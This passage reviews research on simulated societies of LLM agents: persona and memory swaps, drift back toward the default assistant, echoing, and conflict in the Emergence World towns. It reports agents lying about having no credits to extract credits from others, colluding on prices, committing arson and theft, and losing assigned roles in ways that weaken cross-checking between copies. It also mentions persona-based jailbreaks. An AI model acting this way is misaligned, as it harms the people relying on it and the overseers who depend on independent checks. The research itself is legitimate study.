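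The tests so far used copies outside the simulation. Alisch and colleagues also restarted the world from its final state with altered agents in it. This time they exchanged the agents' conversation histories as well as their memories. The authoritarian agent had gone silent by then. An ordinary agent that kept its persona but received the authoritarian agent's memory and history took no action on any platform for 24 hours. All 45 notes it wrote to itself were closer in wording to the authoritarian agent's notes than to those it wrote with its own memory. When the authoritarian agent received the ordinary agent's memory and history, it began to act again, but took only 4 actions, compared with the ordinary agent's 49.

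Silence transfers easily because a model whose context records hours of inactivity tends to stay inactive. Swapping memory and history between two active agents is more informative. Leonard's lasting partner was Mary, and Jacquelynn's was Lakesha. With Leonard's memory and history, the agent with Jacquelynn's persona sent 1,148 directed messages, 37% of them to Leonard's former partners and only 10% to Lakesha. Without the swap, it would have sent 53, all to Lakesha.

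Mary also changed whom she wrote to. In the unaltered continuation she sent 574 messages to Leonard's account. After the exchange she sent it none, but she sent 30 to the account that now had his memory. The relationship moved only partly, because Leonard's account still followed Mary's posts. The agent there, now with Jacquelynn's memory, kept answering her and sent her all 272 of its directed messages. Whom an agent hears from depends on its place in the network as well as on its persona and memory, much as position affected the agents on the empty grid.

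Alisch and colleagues averaged the donor-likeness index over four exchanges of memory and history and two exchanges of persona:

| Behaviour | Donor's memory and history | Donor's persona |
|---|---|---|
| Number of actions | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Amount of reading | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Direct messages rather than posts | 0.93 | 0.13 |
| Traits expressed | 0.53 | −0.05 |
| Wording of notes before acting | 0.59 | −0.9 |

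Exchanging personas and exchanging memory and history both changed how active an agent was, but only exchanging memory and history changed how it communicated. The persona still affected the agent's messages, which moved toward the donor's in content but stayed closer to the agent's own in wording. A negative value means that the agent moved away from its donor.

Persona and memory therefore had nearly equal effects in the tests on copies, but memory had the larger effect in the running world. The conversation history may explain much of this difference, because it gives the model many examples of the agent's past behavior. In a deployed agent that keeps long histories, a short written persona would compete with the same kind of examples.

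### One donor and one model

All 20 pairs used the same authoritarian donor, model and world. The donor was extreme, which made any effect easy to detect. Two ordinary agents with moderately different personas might show a different balance between persona and memory, and a strong enough persona might dominate memory entirely. The live results come from six altered agents in two pairs.

The researchers also did not test how much the authoritarian memory reflected the authoritarian persona. Their ten repeated worlds would allow a cleaner test, because each persona has ten different pasts. Researchers could give an agent the memory that the same persona built up in another run, which would change the agent's experiences but not the persona that wrote them. If these swaps changed an agent's behaviour as much as the authoritarian memory did, experience alone would be a powerful source of difference.

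The findings about pairs depend on the model and the personas. In ten worlds run on Meta's Llama 4 Scout, no pair lasted in four or more worlds, although an excess as large as the original one would have produced about 3.7 such pairs. First-contact expression did not predict lasting pairs there either. Three other collections of personas showed no excess of recurring pairs, but each was tested in only five worlds, too few to detect an effect of the original size.

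Agents do not always narrow to a few partners. The original agents ended with about three lasting partners each, while in one world each, agents on Gemini 3.8 Flash kept 39 of a possible 49 and agents on GLM-4.5-Air kept 23. Whether copies of one model form small, loosely connected groups or one dense network thus depends partly on the model they share.

### Assigned opinions under pressure

A persona can assign an agent an opinion as well as a manner, and other agents' arguments may then weaken that opinion. *Beyond Preset Identities* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 30 agents, of which ten were environmental advocates, ten were supporters of economic growth and ten were neutral residents. The agents heard rational or emotional arguments for the environment or for growth, and talked among themselves. Each condition ran ten times on GPT-4o.

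The agents usually moved only a little from their assigned positions, ending on average 0.9 to 1.3 points away on a seven-point scale. Rational arguments for the environment moved them most. The emotional case for growth moved them by 1.11 points when they could discuss it and by 0.66 when they received the same statements in isolation, so more than half of that movement did not require discussion.

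Agents could shift slightly and still keep their assigned preference. In a separate set of interviews after the emotional case for growth, eight of the ten environmental advocates moved from 7 to 6. They acknowledged the economic concerns but still put the environment first and rated the speaker low on trust. But when Zhang and colleagues sorted agents into the three camps before and after each argument, some had switched: 12 of 30 after the rational environmental case and two of 30 after the rational case for growth. Across all four kinds of argument, 27 of 120 switched.

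Models differed greatly in how firmly they held an assigned opinion. With one set of interviews per model and condition, Gemini 2.5 Flash agents moved by 0.13 to 0.20 points on average, and Llama 3.1 8B agents by 1.95 to 2.00. Llama's agents moved almost equally far whichever side the arguments favoured, so the small model seems to have strayed from its description rather than been persuaded. Under the same instructions, copies of one model might therefore keep their assigned views almost unchanged while copies of another lose theirs.

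In a second study, Zhang and colleagues followed relationships among ten GPT-4o agents in a café. Each had a written role, such as owner, student or tourist, and descriptions of some of the others. Over 75 steps, the share of messages sent to agents the sender had no description of rose from 25% to 44%. Mason, a staff member, and Jonas, a tourist, exchanged no messages in the first 50 steps but 25 messages in the last 25 steps, more than any other pair.

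Mason and Jonas spent these messages planning how to run the café's discussions. Mason proposed shared goals and structured collaboration. Jonas suggested practical steps but objected that too much structure might get in the way of progress. Their partnership grew even as they disagreed about how to proceed, and neither one's written description mentioned the other. Memory of their earlier exchanges probably helped sustain the partnership. But this was a single run, and the researchers had introduced a confrontation into the café at the start of the last 25 steps, which may have brought the two together.

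## Return toward the default assistant character

An agent's persona can also fade when nobody argues against it. Reversion is an agent's movement back toward the default assistant character. For example, an agent playing a surly innkeeper has reverted if it ends the week thanking every guest for a great question. If most agents in a town revert, the differences that the experimenters wrote will shrink because the agents share a default.

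Other changes can look like reversion in a transcript. Agents may converge, each starting to sound like whoever it talks to. An agent may also drift into a style that is neither its persona's nor the default assistant's, as when two agents playing innkeepers end up exchanging mystical verse.

### Telling the directions apart

| Change | The innkeeper moves toward | Two agents with opposite personas that never meet |
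|---|---|---|
| Reversion | The answers the model gives with no persona | Grow alike, because both become courteous |
| Convergence | Its partner | Stay apart, because neither has anyone to copy |
| Drift elsewhere | Neither its partner nor the default | May change, but not toward the default |

Many measures of drift capture its size but not its direction. *SPASM* (2026), for example, asks a simulated character the same questions at several points in a conversation and measures how far each answer's embedding is from that of the first answer. A large distance would be consistent with every row of the table.

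Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, use a measure that does give a direction. They had models debate copies of themselves and then debate other models. Let *a* be where a model's messages end up when it talks to its own copy, *b* where its partner's end up when the partner does the same, and *m* where the model's messages end up when the two talk to each other. All three are embeddings. Then

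pull toward partner = (*m* − *a*) · (*b* − *a*) / |*b* − *a*|²

The pull is 0 if the model has not moved toward its partner and 1 if it has moved all the way. The same formula would measure reversion if *a* were the agent's first answers under its persona and *b* were the model's answers with no persona.

Suppose the innkeeper starts at (0, 0) on a made-up two-dimensional map, the default assistant is at (10, 0), and a melancholy poet the innkeeper talks to is at (0, 10). If the innkeeper ends at (6, 2), its pull toward the default is 0.6 and its pull toward the poet is 0.2, so it has mostly reverted. If it ends at (−4, −3), both pulls are negative and it has drifted elsewhere. The method fails if the poet has also reverted, because the poet and the default are then at the same point. This is especially likely when the agents are built on one model.

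### Why an agent might slide back

Post-training is the most obvious cause, because it trains one character into the model across a huge range of conversations, whereas a persona is usually a few lines of text. When those lines lose influence, the trained character remains. Some agents also seem to soften their personas themselves. In *MICROVERSE* (Ng, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), a few ruthless characters edited their own descriptions to add rules protecting others, though the researchers could not tell whether post-training was the reason.

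The persona's shrinking share of the context may be another cause. Developers usually put the persona in the system prompt, the instructions that come before the conversation. These stay the same length as the conversation grows, so a 200-token persona makes up 10% of a 2,000-token context and 1% of a 20,000-token one. A model does not weigh all text equally, but the persona competes with more and more text. *Measuring and Controlling Persona Drift in Language Model Dialogs* (Li, Liu et al., 2024) reports significant drift in models such as Llama 2 70B within eight rounds of conversation between pairs of chatbots with personas. It attributes the drift partly to the model's attention to early text decaying over a long exchange. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) adds that sycophancy, a model's tendency to please whoever it is talking to, may draw it away from personas that break social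 expectations.

Mutual imitation is a different mechanism, in which an agent picks up the style of the messages it reads, much as the agents on the empty grid picked up one another's hashtags. Imitation alone would make agents more alike without returning them to the default assistant character. But if one of two agents slips into the assistant's manner, the other can follow by imitating it.

### The agent that stopped being Paul

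The clearest evidence on the persona prompt comes from a software fault. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (Fraile Navarro, 2026) describes Paul, a personal agent that ran on Claude Opus 4.5 and talked to its user through the chat service Discord. Software also woke Paul at intervals to check whether anything needed doing. In February 2026, after a series of these checks, the user sent an ordinary greeting, and the agent referred to Paul as someone else and denied that it could reach the user on Discord.

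The software supplied the persona only when a session began and left it out whenever the session resumed, although the earlier conversation, in which the agent spoke as Paul, was still in the context. Fraile Navarro had first suspected that the repeated checks had worn the persona away. But when the system prompt included the persona on every turn, no failure appeared in 46 attempts, even in an exact replay of the incident.

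In the main experiment, the agent went through 1, 3, 7 or 15 automatic checks before a human greeted it. When the prompt for its persona, Paul, was missing from resumed turns, 37 of 40 sessions failed in some way, compared with none of 20 when it was present. More checks did not make failure more likely, but what came just before the greeting did matter, since none of 20 agents lost the persona when a human conversation full of references to Paul replaced the checks. Restoring the persona prompt for the greeting brought Paul back in all ten sessions, and in all ten of another set where the restored prompt omitted the note that the user was on Discord. In all five sessions where the prompt was restored partway through a conversation, the agent spoke of Paul as someone else before the change and as itself afterward.

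Some of the agents reverted without any obvious sign. When the user contradicted the agent, as in the original incident, 13 of 37 agents returned to normal conversation. In a follow-up, Fraile Navarro asked agents that had recovered this way whom the user was talking to. Of these 18 agents, one answered as Paul and the other 17 identified themselves first as Claude. All 17 agents that had kept the persona throughout answered as Paul.

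These results support the view that the persona prompt keeps an agent from returning to its default character, and they are evidence against the idea that a few repetitive exchanges weaken a persona. They provide less evidence about very long contexts, since even 15 short checks add little text. After the persona disappeared, the system prompt still contained more than 27,000 characters of the software's own instructions, which may have pushed the model toward an assistant's identity. Smallville's harness put an agent's name and traits into many of its prompts, which should protect against a fault like this one. An observer of a town with such a fault could easily conclude that long experience makes agents lose their characters.

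### The assistant axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for the default character inside three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They found it as follows:

1. They drew up 275 roles, such as gamer, oracle and hive, and had each model play each role while answering 240 questions. With five versions of each role's prompt, this gave 1,200 answers per role.
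2. Another language model judged whether each answer was in character, and the researchers kept only those that were.
3. They recorded the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while writing, and averaged them into one vector for each role.
4. They did the same for the model answering as itself.
5. They subtracted the average of the role vectors from the default vector. The resulting direction is the assistant axis.

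A separate analysis also suggests that this direction is important. Without using the default vector, Lu and colleagues looked for the dimension along which the roles differed most. It had bards and ghosts at one end and consultants and reviewers at the other, and it was nearly the same in all three models. The default assistant was very close to one end of this dimension, but well inside the range of the roles on the next nine dimensions.

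Lu and colleagues then added multiples of the axis to a model's activations as it wrote, a technique called steering. When they asked Qwen to play a debugger and give its name, it answered that it was Qwen, a language model. When they steered it away from the assistant, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. Strong steering often produced mystical or theatrical prose.

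The default character seems to come partly from pretraining. Lu and colleagues also steered two models that had only been pretrained. When steered toward the assistant, these models more often described their purpose as that of a supportive professional, such as a therapist or consultant, and less often in religious terms. Post-training therefore seems to build the assistant partly from helpful human characters that the model learned in pretraining.

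### Conversations that move a model away

Lu and colleagues tested how well the default holds up in conversations of up to 15 turns, with other models playing the users. They ran 100 conversations on each of four subjects and gave the tested model no system prompt. The model stayed near the assistant end of the axis in coding and writing conversations but moved steadily away in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. Emotional disclosures and pressing the model to reflect on its own workings moved it away, while practical questions and requests for bounded tasks kept it in place.

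The user's latest message was a good predictor of where the model's next reply would fall on the axis (*R*² between 0.53 and 0.77, where 1 is perfect prediction), but a poor predictor of how far that reply would be from the previous one (*R*² of 0.10). A model's position thus seems to depend more on what someone has just asked than on gradual drift. In a simulated town, an agent whose neighbours ask for recipes might stay close to the assistant character, while one whose neighbours ask about grief might move away from it.

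The farther a role had moved a model from the default assistant, the more often the model complied with a harmful request on the next turn (correlations of 0.39 to 0.52). But distance did not guarantee compliance. Models playing a demon complied more often than models playing an angel, though the two roles were about equally far from the assistant.

Lu and colleagues also tested a way to hold a model in place, called activation capping. It applies the rule

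*h* ← *h* − *v* · min(⟨*h*, *v*⟩ − *τ*, 0)

where *h* is the model's activation at one layer, *v* is the axis, ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ is how far the activation lies along the axis, and *τ* is the lowest value allowed. If *v* has length 1, *τ* is 5 and the activation lies at 3, the rule adds 2 and brings it up to 5. If the activation already lies at 7, the rule changes nothing. With the best settings, capping cut harmful responses to prompts that used a persona to get around the model's safeguards by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on four tests of ability.

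Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training steers models toward the assistant region but "only loosely tethers them to it". This weakens the simplest version of reversion, in which every agent returns to the assistant character if it runs for long enough. However, the conversation experiment measured how models without personas leave the default, so it does not show how fast an agent with a persona returns to it.

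Long coding sessions can also move a model away from its default. *ContextEcho* (2026) compared 23 models from ten organisations and found that 17 lost the assistant's manner by 0.30 or more, on a measure where the largest loss was 1.00. Replacing the earlier part of a session with a summary did not reliably reverse the change. These losses seem to contradict Lu and colleagues' finding that coding keeps a model near its default, but their conversations were much shorter and they measured activations instead of behaviour.

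### How personas hold up in conversation

The best test for reversion compares an agent that has a persona with the same model without one, as *Persistent Personas?* (2025) does. Over long dialogues, agents lost their characters' knowledge, style and consistency. In dialogues about the persona, they also came to answer general instructions about as well as the model with no persona. Agents lost more of their character when the dialogue had a practical goal. This fits the finding that bounded tasks keep a model near the assistant end of its axis, and it matters for simulations where agents mostly run errands.

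Frisch and Giulianelli (2024), in *LLM Agents in Interaction*, ran an early experiment with two groups of GPT-3.5 agents. The prompt described the "creative" agents as extroverted, agreeable, conscientious, neurotic and open to experience, and the "analytical" agents as the opposite on all five. Each agent took a Big Five test, wrote a personal story, and took the test again. A classifier using word counts identified which group had written a story with 98.5% accuracy. When agents wrote after reading a story from the other group, accuracy fell to 66.15%, compared with about 50% for guessing.

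In their stories, the two groups seem to have converged. The creative agents changed more and used more of the sad and negative words that had been typical of the analytical agents, which is hard to explain as a return to a cheerful assistant. On the questionnaires, however, the analytical agents' scores rose on all five traits after they wrote alone and changed less after they read another agent's story, so imitation cannot be the main cause of the change. Higher agreeableness would fit a return to the default, but higher neuroticism probably would not. Every group had a persona, so it is impossible to say how close either came to the default. Each agent also read only one story.

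In *Examining Identity Drift in Conversations of LLM Agents*, Choi, Hong and colleagues (2024) used longer conversations, in which two agents on the same model discussed 36 personal themes from a psychological study of how people become close. The agents filled in 14 questionnaires after 12, 24 and 36 themes, and the researchers counted how many of 40 scores did not change significantly. Among the Llama 3.1 models, the smallest had 23 such scores, and the two larger ones had 6 and 7.

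The small models were probably steady because they never left their default character. They often answered that they were an AI and had no such experiences, or explained the concept instead. The large models invented personal histories, which entered the context and influenced later answers, so they drifted partly by moving away from the assistant character. Adding a persona did not reliably prevent drift. GPT-4o kept 5 scores steady without a persona and 2 or 6 with one, depending on the kind. The largest Llama kept 7 steady without a persona and 10 or 16 with one, but Choi and colleagues ran half as many conversations for each kind of persona as they did without one, which makes real changes harder to detect.

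Companion chatbots have to keep one character for much longer. Ng and colleagues cite a 2026 evaluation by Venkit and colleagues of persona collapse in AI companions, along with other long tests that expose failures such as drift and echoing. *BRIDGE*, which proposes a remedy, describes characters that slowly slip out of role, such as a forgetful detective who suddenly recalls a vivid childhood memory. The detective loses the persona but doesn't revert to the default assistant.

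### Echoing

An agent can also take on its partner's role. In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) studied conversations between agents with different interests, mainly a customer and a seller. In the hotel version, the customer's agent wanted the best room within a budget and the hotel's agent wanted revenue. In one conversation, the customer's agent began to talk like the hotel and proposed a package, which the hotel's agent accepted.

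Across 66 combinations of models, settings and prompts and more than 2,500 conversations, rates of echoing ranged from 5% to 70%. GPT-4o checked the conversations for echoing and agreed with human reviewers on about 91% of a sample of 150. Echoing usually began after an agent had spoken seven or more times. Telling the customer's agent that it was not responsible for the hotel's success reduced echoing but did not eliminate it. Requiring structured responses lowered the rate to 9%.

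Customers' agents echoed more often than sellers' agents. If echoing were only imitation, the two sides should copy each other about equally. Shekkizhar and colleagues suggest that training data may emphasise the business's side of such exchanges. A seller who asks what the customer needs and offers options is also much like the default assistant, so a customer's agent that starts to talk like a seller may be both reverting and imitating. Pairing the customer's agent with a rude seller would help separate the two explanations, since reversion would make the customer's agent courteous and imitation would make it rude.

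### Where copies of a model end up when they talk to each other

Ko and Geiping had copies of the same model debate each other, which removes any influence from a different model. The debates ran for 20 turns on each of 20 controversial topics. Copies of every model began with similar messages, then moved to a region of the embedding space characteristic of their model, even when the researchers gave them no side to argue. The models also differed in manner. A language model judging the transcripts scored Nemotron's copies at 0.84 for agreement and Grok 4.1's at 0.12, while Claude Haiku's copies stood out for commenting on the conversation itself. The default character that copies return to therefore depends on who trained them.

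When different models debated each other, their final messages were on average 23.6% closer together than when each model talked to its own copy. Models also moved in directions that led neither toward their partner nor back to their usual manner. This sideways movement averaged about 0.8 of the distance between the two models' usual end points, more than any model's average movement toward its partner. Some of it must be ordinary variation, since no two closing messages have identical embeddings, but the rest would count as drift in some other direction.

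In Anthropic's 2025 tests of Claude Opus 4, as summarised by Ko and Geiping, more than 90% of the model's conversations with itself moved from philosophical exploration to mutual gratitude and then to symbolic messages with a very small vocabulary. Anthropic called this end state a "spiritual bliss" attractor. One proposed explanation is that each copy returns a slightly stronger version of its partner's positive tendencies, and the effect builds up over many turns. The agents in Project Vend also had late-night talks, which the section on that shop describes.

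Lu and colleagues found that philosophical discussions about AI moved the models they tested away from the default assistant character, and that strong steering in that direction often produced mystical language. Two copies of Claude that begin by discussing consciousness may drift the same way, though Lu and colleagues did not test Claude. If so, copies with nothing to do can become extremely alike without ending up as assistants. Project Sid's developers had to break up loops of polite agreement, which may have been a milder case of agents amplifying each other's behavior.

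### Newer models and the limit on difference

Newer models do not always hold personas better. In Shekkizhar and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 echoed least on average, but the much older Llama 3.1 models also had low rates, 11.5% and 9.1%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash echoed often in every setting. Models that reason before answering echoed in 32.8% of conversations, compared with 37.7% for other models, and more reasoning effort made almost no difference. *ContextEcho* found that neither a model's family nor its level of reasoning alone predicted how much it drifted. Claude Opus 4.5 kept Paul's identity whenever the persona was in the system prompt. When the persona was missing from the prompt, the model usually lost that identity after an automatic check, so the design of the harness can matter more than the model's age.

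Reversion can reduce differences in manner, but it need not erase them. In Alisch and colleagues' ten worlds, the traits agents showed at the start still predicted much of how they expressed themselves on average. Characters also differ in ways other than their position on the assistant axis, so two agents could both move back toward the assistant while one stayed blunter or more solitary than the other. Reversion also leaves an agent's memories, trade and friendships in place, since these depend on records that the harness keeps. In OpenLife, agents sounded alike in public chat while their private writing grew easier to tell apart.

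Agents that sound alike can still take opposite positions. In Ko and Geiping's debates, Grok 4.1 agents supporting and opposing a proposal came to write similar messages but kept their opposing views. Gemini and GPT agents on both sides tended to soften toward neutral, which is consistent with both a return to the default assistant character and convergence between the agents.

The loss of an assigned role matters most when a company relies on copies to oppose one another, for example by having one check another's work. This failure may not show up in ordinary results. In Shekkizhar and colleagues' tests, a customer's agent that had begun to speak for the hotel still booked a room. About 93% of the conversations ended in a completed deal, and they found the echoing in these conversations.

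## How often same-model agents come into conflict

Some researchers suspect that agents built on one model normally fail to oppose each other, and that they get along too well to resemble a group of people. For example, an agent bargaining for a customer may start speaking for the hotel instead. Yet in one simulated town, ten copies of a single model committed 683 punches, thefts and acts of arson in 15 days. Both observations bear on whether copies would act as a bloc, but comparing them requires a clear definition of conflict.

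### Conflict, disagreement, competition and rule-breaking

Agents are in conflict when they act against one another's goals. An agent that steals a neighbour's last coins, so that the neighbour cannot buy food, is in conflict with it. Three other kinds of behaviour are easy to confuse with this:

- Disagreement means holding different opinions. Two agents who vote opposite ways on a tax and then both pay it disagree without any conflict.
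- Competition means trying to win something that only some can have. Two bakers who enter the same cake contest are competing, and conflict begins if one of them wrecks the other's oven.
- Rule-breaking means doing something the rules forbid. An agent that fishes out of season in a lake nobody else uses breaks a rule but opposes no one.

Theft is both conflict and rule-breaking, but a lawful vote to expel a resident is conflict that breaks no rule. A count of crimes is therefore only a rough guide to how much conflict a town had.

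### The claim that copies are too harmonious

Agents running on one model reportedly agree and cooperate far more than people in the same position would. Researchers usually give some mix of four explanations. Post-training rewards agreeable answers, so every copy starts out obliging. Copies also share assumptions from training, so they tend to find the same things plausible. Most simulated worlds contain no real scarcity, so agents have little to fight over. Finally, experimenters rarely give agents opposed goals. Project Sid's two tax camps, for example, never appeared in the same run. Studies that do set agents against each other, such as those with guards and prisoners, often do so by assigning rank.

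If the agents get along because of post-training, they should continue to do so when food runs out, but if they get along because food is plentiful, they should stop.

Much of the early evidence for the claim concerns opinions. In *Simulating Opinion Dynamics with Networks of LLM-based Agents* (Chuang, Goyal and colleagues, 2024), agents discussed factual questions such as climate change. The groups moved toward the scientifically accurate answer, and opinions stayed divided only when the researchers prompted agents to favour information that confirmed what they already believed. The models are now old, and the finding is better evidence of shared knowledge than of goodwill, since agents that agree about the climate could still quarrel over money.

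*Shall We Team Up* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2024) placed agents in three competitive settings, including a pricing game between rival firms. The agents still gradually began to cooperate without being told to. When rival firms cooperate on prices, it hurts their customers, so the pricing game is a small example of the collusion that worries safety researchers.

Copies can also coordinate without discussing it when their interests match. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, repeatedly paired agents at random and rewarded each pair for picking the same name from a list. Each agent saw only its own recent rounds, but whole groups of 24 settled on a single name. No agent could gain by holding out, so the result doesn't show what copies do when their interests clash.

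Ko and Geiping's debates between copies showed that agreeableness also varies with the model. A test of the over-harmony claim therefore needs several models, real scarcity, and some way for agents to hurt each other.

### A town where agents can starve

For *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) at Emergence AI, which develops agent software, ran five copies of one simulated town for up to 15 days, with ten agents in each. Four of the towns each used a single model for every agent (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast or GPT-5-mini), and the fifth mixed all four models.

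The agents need ComputeCredits, the town's currency, to survive. Each starts with three. An agent's energy falls constantly, recharging costs credits, and the agent dies if its energy reaches zero. Every few days the agents pitch their recent work at a grant ceremony, and their peers vote on who should receive the credits. An agent can also ask others for credits or steal up to ten at a time.

The harness offers more than 120 tools, some of which work only in certain places. Agents can vote at the town hall and do research at the library, and they can also punch, intimidate, steal and set buildings on fire. Proposals can amend the constitution, reallocate credits, or add or remove an agent, and they pass when 70% of all agents support them.

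Each agent had personality traits and one of ten written roles, some of which encouraged conflict. The description of Anchor, the conflict mediator, called for manufacturing productive conflict, including through physical confrontations. Blackbox, the intelligence specialist, was to take what it could and trade in secrets. The prompt also gave every agent a need called influence, which falls over time. It listed punching and intimidating others among the ways to restore influence, along with hugging and kissing, though the next sentence stated that physical violence was criminal.

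All of this was the same in every town, so large differences between the towns should come from the model or from chance.

### What happened in the five towns

The crime totals below come from *Emergence World*, Emergence AI's post announcing the results. The other figures come from the paper by Akkil and colleagues.

| Town | Crimes | Violations as a share of actions | Alive at the end | Confirmed deceptions |
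|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 0% | 10 of 10 | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 5.3% | 10 of 10 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 4.6% | None after about four days | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0.4% | None after seven days | 0 |
| Mixed | 352 or 237 | 0.04% to 4.2%, depending on the model | 3 of 10 | 12 |

Grok's total is much smaller than Gemini's mainly because Grok's agents died. The ten Gemini agents committed 683 crimes in 15 days, or about 4.6 per agent per day. The ten Grok agents committed 183 crimes in four days, which is also about 4.6 per agent per day, and the true rate is higher if some of them died before the fourth day.

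The Grok town turned violent within hours. Blackbox punched Anchor, who punched back. About an hour later Flora, the resource strategist, threatened Anchor and stole its credits, and Anchor threatened Flora in return. Five agents had committed violations by the end of the first day, and the punches, threats and thefts continued for the rest of the run.

Extinction is a poor measure of fighting, however, because agents die only when they run out of energy or the others vote to remove them. Gemini's agents committed the most crimes and all survived. GPT-5-mini's agents hardly ever fought, committing only two crimes, but they were the worst at working together and all died. *AI社会实验* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu, describes them as endlessly discussing plans for cooperation while nobody earned the credits they needed. According to Akkil and colleagues, they put forward proposals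 but never cast a vote.

The company's two accounts of the mixed town give different crime totals. The post reports 352, while the paper's breakdown by agent adds up to 237, and neither explains the gap. The paper also gives two counts of Flora's arsons in the same run, 28 in the breakdown and 56 in a narrative. The totals are best treated as approximate.

Crimes in the mixed town rose steeply and then levelled off. Akkil and colleagues suggest that the behaviour may have saturated or that the agents had developed some restraint. According to the post, seven of the ten agents had died, which is a simpler explanation.

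### The 98% vote

The Claude town is the best evidence for over-harmony. Its agents cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, and 98% of the votes were in favour. Fortune (2026) reports 332 votes in favour, but that is the total, and about 325 were in favour. The prompt had instructed agents to weigh each proposal critically and not simply vote for everything. Under the constitution, agents had to express a view but did not have to conform.

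The voting rules probably exaggerate the consensus. The proposer counted as a yes, and a proposal passed automatically once it had six more yes votes. The 58 proposals drew an average of 5.7 votes each, about as many as they needed to pass. If voting closed at that point, the last three agents to reach the town hall never had their views recorded, and the figures would look much the same even if the slower voters had doubts about most proposals.

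Even so, the agents easily found six supporters for their proposals. They ratified twelve measures on the first day, including a tax on inactivity and a rule that public claims must be testable. They added 32 articles to the constitution during the run, compared with 12 in the Gemini town. Gemini's votes were between 55% and 85% in favour, which Akkil and colleagues consider healthy. Fortune and the company's post place Grok in the same range, but the paper describes a small number of proposals with high approval.

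### Lies that the crime count missed

Akkil and colleagues count only successful punches, thefts and acts of arson as crimes. Their count therefore measures the use of three tools and leaves out whatever agents do to each other by talking. It includes burning an empty building, even if that harms nobody, but not tricking a neighbour out of its money.

To find deception, the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Flash read all 70,489 actions from the five towns, and they checked what it flagged against records of credits, votes and proposals. The model had flagged true complaints about real thefts as fabrications. In the mixed town, only 12 of 28 flags remained after the check.

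The Claude town had the most confirmed deceptions. In 18 cases, an agent told others that it had no credits and would shut down unless someone sent it one, while the ledger showed unspent credits. The other 11 flags came from two experiments in which agents spread false claims to see whether others would believe them. A lie told to five neighbours counted as five flags, and Akkil and colleagues estimate that the 29 flags came from about six episodes. Over 15 days, 18 cases is roughly one a day, about the same rate as Grok's four in four days.

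This is conflict, though a mild kind, because the liar takes credits that the giver needs to stay alive. *How to Count AIs* would lead one to expect this kind of clash, since each copy was looking after itself. The Claude agents never hit or robbed each other, but some exploited the others' generosity.

Agents rarely followed through on offers to buy votes or pay bribes. Grok's agents offered to buy votes about 25 times and offered bribes five times. Across all five towns, Akkil and colleagues could confirm only two bought votes and no completed bribes.

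### Where Mira and Flora lived

The best-known story from the experiment concerns two agents, Mira and Flora. Antena 3's Romanian news report *Un experiment șocant arată cum agenții AI se îndrăgostesc, incendiază orașe* tells it under a heading about Gemini agents, which suggests they lived in the Gemini town. Huxiu places them in the mixed town. The company's post describes the case without naming a town.

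The same ten characters lived in all five towns, so each town had a Mira and a Flora. One of the confirmed liars is the Mira in the Grok town, and the Flora in the Claude town proposed the tax on inactivity. According to the paper's list of agents and models, the Mira and Flora in the story lived in the mixed town and both ran on Gemini 3 Flash, so Antena 3 is right about the model and Huxiu is right about the town.

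In Antena 3's account, the two fell in love, despaired of how the others governed the town, and set fire to the town hall, a pier and an office tower. They later broke up. Mira then cast the deciding vote for her own removal, which she described in her diary, according to Emergence AI, as the only remaining act that preserved coherence. The words "love" and "guilt" come from the agents' messages and from journalists. The harness invited agents to record relationships, offered "romantic partner" as a label, and encouraged them to flirt and kiss, so it is not surprising that the model wrote a romance.

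Akkil and colleagues attribute 91% of the mixed town's 237 violations to two agents, Flora (114) and Mira (102). Both ran on Gemini 3 Flash and had formed an alliance against the rest of the town, which looks more like copies acting as a bloc than anything else in the experiment. But Anchor, which ran on the same model, was not part of the alliance and committed only three violations, and the alliance fell apart before the run ended.

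The two Claude agents in the mixed town, Kade and Lovely, also worked together. Lovely published a statistical analysis of the town's behaviour that built on Kade's earlier writing, and the two later signed a joint letter to a prospective new resident. Each agent's prompt named the model it ran on, so copies might have been able to recognise each other if they discussed it. But two pairs among ten agents could easily have formed by chance, and the researchers did not test whether copies sought each other out.

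### A peaceful model among violent neighbours

According to the company's post, Claude agents were peaceful in their own town but adopted intimidation and theft when they lived among other models. Akkil and colleagues call this normative drift, in which an agent's conduct moves toward the norms of those around it. Huxiu adds that the Claude agents learned these behaviours to survive.

The evidence is three acts by one agent, Kade. By the tenth day, Flora had burned Kade's home twice and the library twice. Kade threatened Flora once and then stole from her twice, its only violations in 4,122 actions. Lovely committed none. Kade acted only against the agent that had burned its home, so retaliation explains these acts without supposing that Kade had adopted the town's norms. No one burned Kade's home in the Claude town, so Kade's peaceful record there does not show how it would have responded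 to arson.

Grok's agents changed far more, with violations falling from 4.6% of their actions in their own town to 0.4% in the mixed one. Akkil and colleagues attribute the drop to a law-abiding majority, but elsewhere they describe the Claude agents as surrounded by a violent majority. The breakdown by agent supports the first description, since eight of the ten agents committed only 21 violations between them.

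Retaliation may explain the drop, even if the agents' norms did not change. Agents in the Grok town usually answered a punch with another punch, so one attack could start a long chain. In the mixed town, Grok agents lived among agents that seldom hit back, so a chain would end after one punch. Retaliation could also make a population of copies more violent than any one of them would be elsewhere, because every copy responds to an attack in the same way. With three Grok agents in one run, this remains a guess.

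### How far to trust these figures

Akkil and colleagues ran each town several times but published only one representative run of each. They report that the broad outcome was the same every time but the numbers varied. Without the other runs, nobody outside the company can tell whether Gemini, which committed 683 crimes in the published run, might have committed 300 or 1,000 in another. Chance could explain the difference between Gemini's crime rate and Grok's, but probably not the gap between 0 and 683 crimes.

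The researchers also chose cheaper versions of each developer's models and ran Grok with its reasoning switched off. They state that the study does not rank models or make causal claims. Larger or newer models from the same developers might behave differently in the same town.

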